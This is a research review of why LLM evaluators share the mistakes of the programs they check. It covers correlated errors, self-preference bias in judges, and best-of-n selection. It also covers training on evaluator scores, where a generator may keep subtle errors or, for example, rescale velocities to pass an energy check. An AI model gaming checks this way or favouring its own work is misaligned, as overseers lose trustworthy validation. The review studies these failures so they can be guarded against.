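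Different programmers make the same mistakes. In a 1986 experiment by Knight and Leveson, 27 people independently programmed the same missile-launch decision, and their programs failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would explain. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents from several vendors, using three programming languages. The researchers ran a million random inputs through the 48 programs that had passed an initial test. At least two programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the programs had failed independently.

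Many of the faulty versions contained the same geometric mistake. The program has to decide whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, but the agents often calculated the circle that passes through all three points. For the points (0, 0), (2, 0) and (1, 0.1), that circle has a radius of 5.05, although a circle of radius 1 contains them. An evaluator that made the same mistake would confirm the wrong answer.

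Showing the evaluator the code can make it share more of the code's mistakes. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) had language models write formal specifications from a requirement and a program that was sometimes wrong. When a specification let a wrong program pass, it was usually because the model had adapted the specification to the program's error. This explained 82% of such cases for GPT-5.5.

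### How much does a second evaluator add?

If two evaluators each miss 20% of wrong simulation models and their misses are independent, they both miss only 4%. If the misses correlate, the share is

m² + r · m · (1 − m)

where m is the 20% and r is the correlation, which is 0 for unrelated misses and 1 for identical ones. With r = 0.39, both miss 10%. For the 50 wrong programs from the strong generator, this means that one evaluator accepts 10, two independent ones both accept 2, and two correlated ones both accept 5. If a rejection by either evaluator is enough to reject a program, the second one also raises the number of false alarms, from 95 to about 147 with the same correlation and to about 180 without it.

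The figure of 0.39 comes from Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*. Nine language models from seven families decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The majority opinion of 100 people served as the correct answer. Kohli estimates the number of independent judges that k correlated judges are worth as

k / (1 + (k − 1) · r)

This gives 1.4 for two judges and 2.2 for nine. All nine models agreed on 319 items and were wrong on 9.1% of them. If their errors had been independent, that rate would have been about 0.02%.

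Some of these "errors" may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences. But the correlation was higher, at 0.44, in a test where the models chose between two answers, one of which was known to be better. Using an evaluator from another vendor doesn't guarantee independence either, since the highest correlation, 0.60, was between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Studies in other fields also find strongly related errors:

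- In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of three language models had an average correlation of 0.77. Typical values for people are 0.1 to 0.3.
- In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model reached 90.5%.
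- *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models agree more often when both are wrong.

None of these studies involved simulation results. Arithmetic errors may be more random than misreadings, so a second evaluator could be better at catching a wrong cosine than a wrong arrangement of springs.

A second opinion can still be useful. When Ron and colleagues combined their 48 programs in every group of three and let the majority decide, the average number of failures fell from 387 to 131 per million inputs. However, one very bad program caused more than half of the individual failures, and without it the average for single programs would have been about 173. The worst groups of three still failed on 419 inputs, so voting removed unusual mistakes much better than common ones.

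### Do language models favour their own work?

Research on self-preference bias goes back to at least 2023, according to *Who Judges Matters* (2026), and later work found that models also favor others from the same family. According to *UDA* (2025), language models rated their own answers anywhere from 38% lower to 90% higher than other judges did. Such comparisons are hard to interpret when there is no objectively correct answer.

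In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) asked twelve language models to judge whether programs would pass software tests with known results. GPT-5 was right in 97% of cases. But when a program failed a test, GPT-5 was 20 times as likely to say it had passed if the program was its own rather than an unrelated model's. The ratio was 1.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and Qwen3 235B showed no clear preference for its own programs.

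Part of the explanation may be that a good programmer's remaining errors are hard to spot. When Pombal and colleagues compared programs of similar difficulty, GPT-5's ratio dropped to between 7 and 15 in three groups and to zero in the easiest group. The rest need not be favouritism, because GPT-5 may miss the same bug when judging a program that it missed when writing it.

Preferences for code can also depend on its style, a source of bias that hiding the code removes. In *Style, Not Self* (2026), Claude Haiku chose its own solution over DeepSeek's in 75% of cases, while Gemini and DeepSeek chose Claude's in 63–64%. When only one of two solutions contained a docstring, a short description inside the code, Claude chose that solution 84% of the time.

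*Architecture as Capability Equalizer for Coding Agents* reports no same-family bias at all. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5 scored the same programs from 1 to 10, and GPT-5 gave higher scores to all three families:

| Programs written by models from | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 7.55 | 8.22 | 0.67 |
| OpenAI | 6.94 | 7.94 | 1.00 |
| Google | 6.60 | 7.67 | 1.08 |

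The difference was smallest for Anthropic's programs, which would fit a slight preference by Claude, but it was largest for Google's. If both judges favoured their own family, it should have been largest for OpenAI's. Each row has only eight to ten programs, too few to show whether the judges have such a preference. The comparison also measures how generously the judges score, whereas Pombal and colleagues measured false acceptances, which matter more for self-validation.

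### Choosing the best of many attempts

A generator can write ten simulation programs for one problem and keep one that the evaluator accepts. This often works, but it gives wrong programs more chances to pass. Suppose the generator can't solve the problem, and the evaluator has an independent 20% chance of accepting each wrong program. The chance that at least one passes is 20% with one attempt, 67% with five and 89% with ten. The user sees only the accepted program and may not know how many the evaluator rejected before it.

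Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) studied this kind of selection in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, using questions in mathematics, logic and general knowledge. If a generator keeps trying until the checker accepts an answer, its success rate approaches the checker's precision, which is the share of accepted answers that are correct. The improvement is therefore at most that precision minus the generator's original success rate. In the opening example, this limit is 32 percentage points for the weak generator and 4 for the strong one.

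The researchers tested this prediction with 144 pairs of generator and checker. The predicted improvements matched the measured ones better with up to ten attempts than with three, as expected for a long-run limit. Selection helped least when a model checked its own answers. The more the checker's own solutions resembled the generator's, the more wrong answers it accepted. Strong reasoning models such as Qwen3 gained almost nothing from checking their own answers, possibly because they already check their work while solving a problem. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's solutions.

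Using the score as a training reward could have a stronger effect, because it changes the generator. Suppose 400 of the weak generator's 500 errors are obvious ones that the evaluator always catches, and 100 are subtle ones that it never catches. Training removes the obvious errors, since they earn no reward, but leaves the subtle ones. The generator now gets 900 of 1,000 programs right, up from 500. But the evaluator's catch rate has dropped from 80% to zero, and all 90 of its rejections are false alarms. Training could also make subtle errors more common if they are easier to produce than correct programs. For example, a program that rescales the velocities to keep the total energy constant would pass an energy check even if the motion were wrong.

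No published experiment seems to have trained a generator on an evaluator's scores for simulation models. Even simpler rewards have flaws, though. *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026) found that the automatic checkers used in training to compare answers with known solutions accepted 16% of answers that were off by one. Pombal and colleagues expect self-preference to make such problems worse, but they haven't tested this.

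One remedy is to use a different language model as evaluator, which the results of Lu and colleagues support. Kohli's correlations suggest measuring how much the two models' errors differ rather than judging by vendor.

Another remedy is to keep some checks out of the selection. For instance, a generator selected on its table of displacements could be tested on a second run with a different starting position. These checks should differ in kind from the evaluator's. In *Certified Program Synthesis with a Multi-Modal Verifier* (2026), automatically generated test inputs exposed two of seven wrong specifications that a language-model judge had accepted. Hidden tests written entirely by a language model may leave gaps, because *Rethinking Verification for LLM Code Generation* (2025) found that such tests focus on typical language-model errors and often miss human ones.

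The most direct remedy is regular comparison with expert-written simulation models. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) uses cases with human labels to estimate a judge's error rates and correct its average scores. The labels need renewing after each round of training because the mix of errors may have changed. The comparison also needs many cases when errors are rare. If an expert checks 100 randomly chosen accepted programs and finds no errors, up to about 3% of all accepted programs could still be wrong, at 95% confidence.
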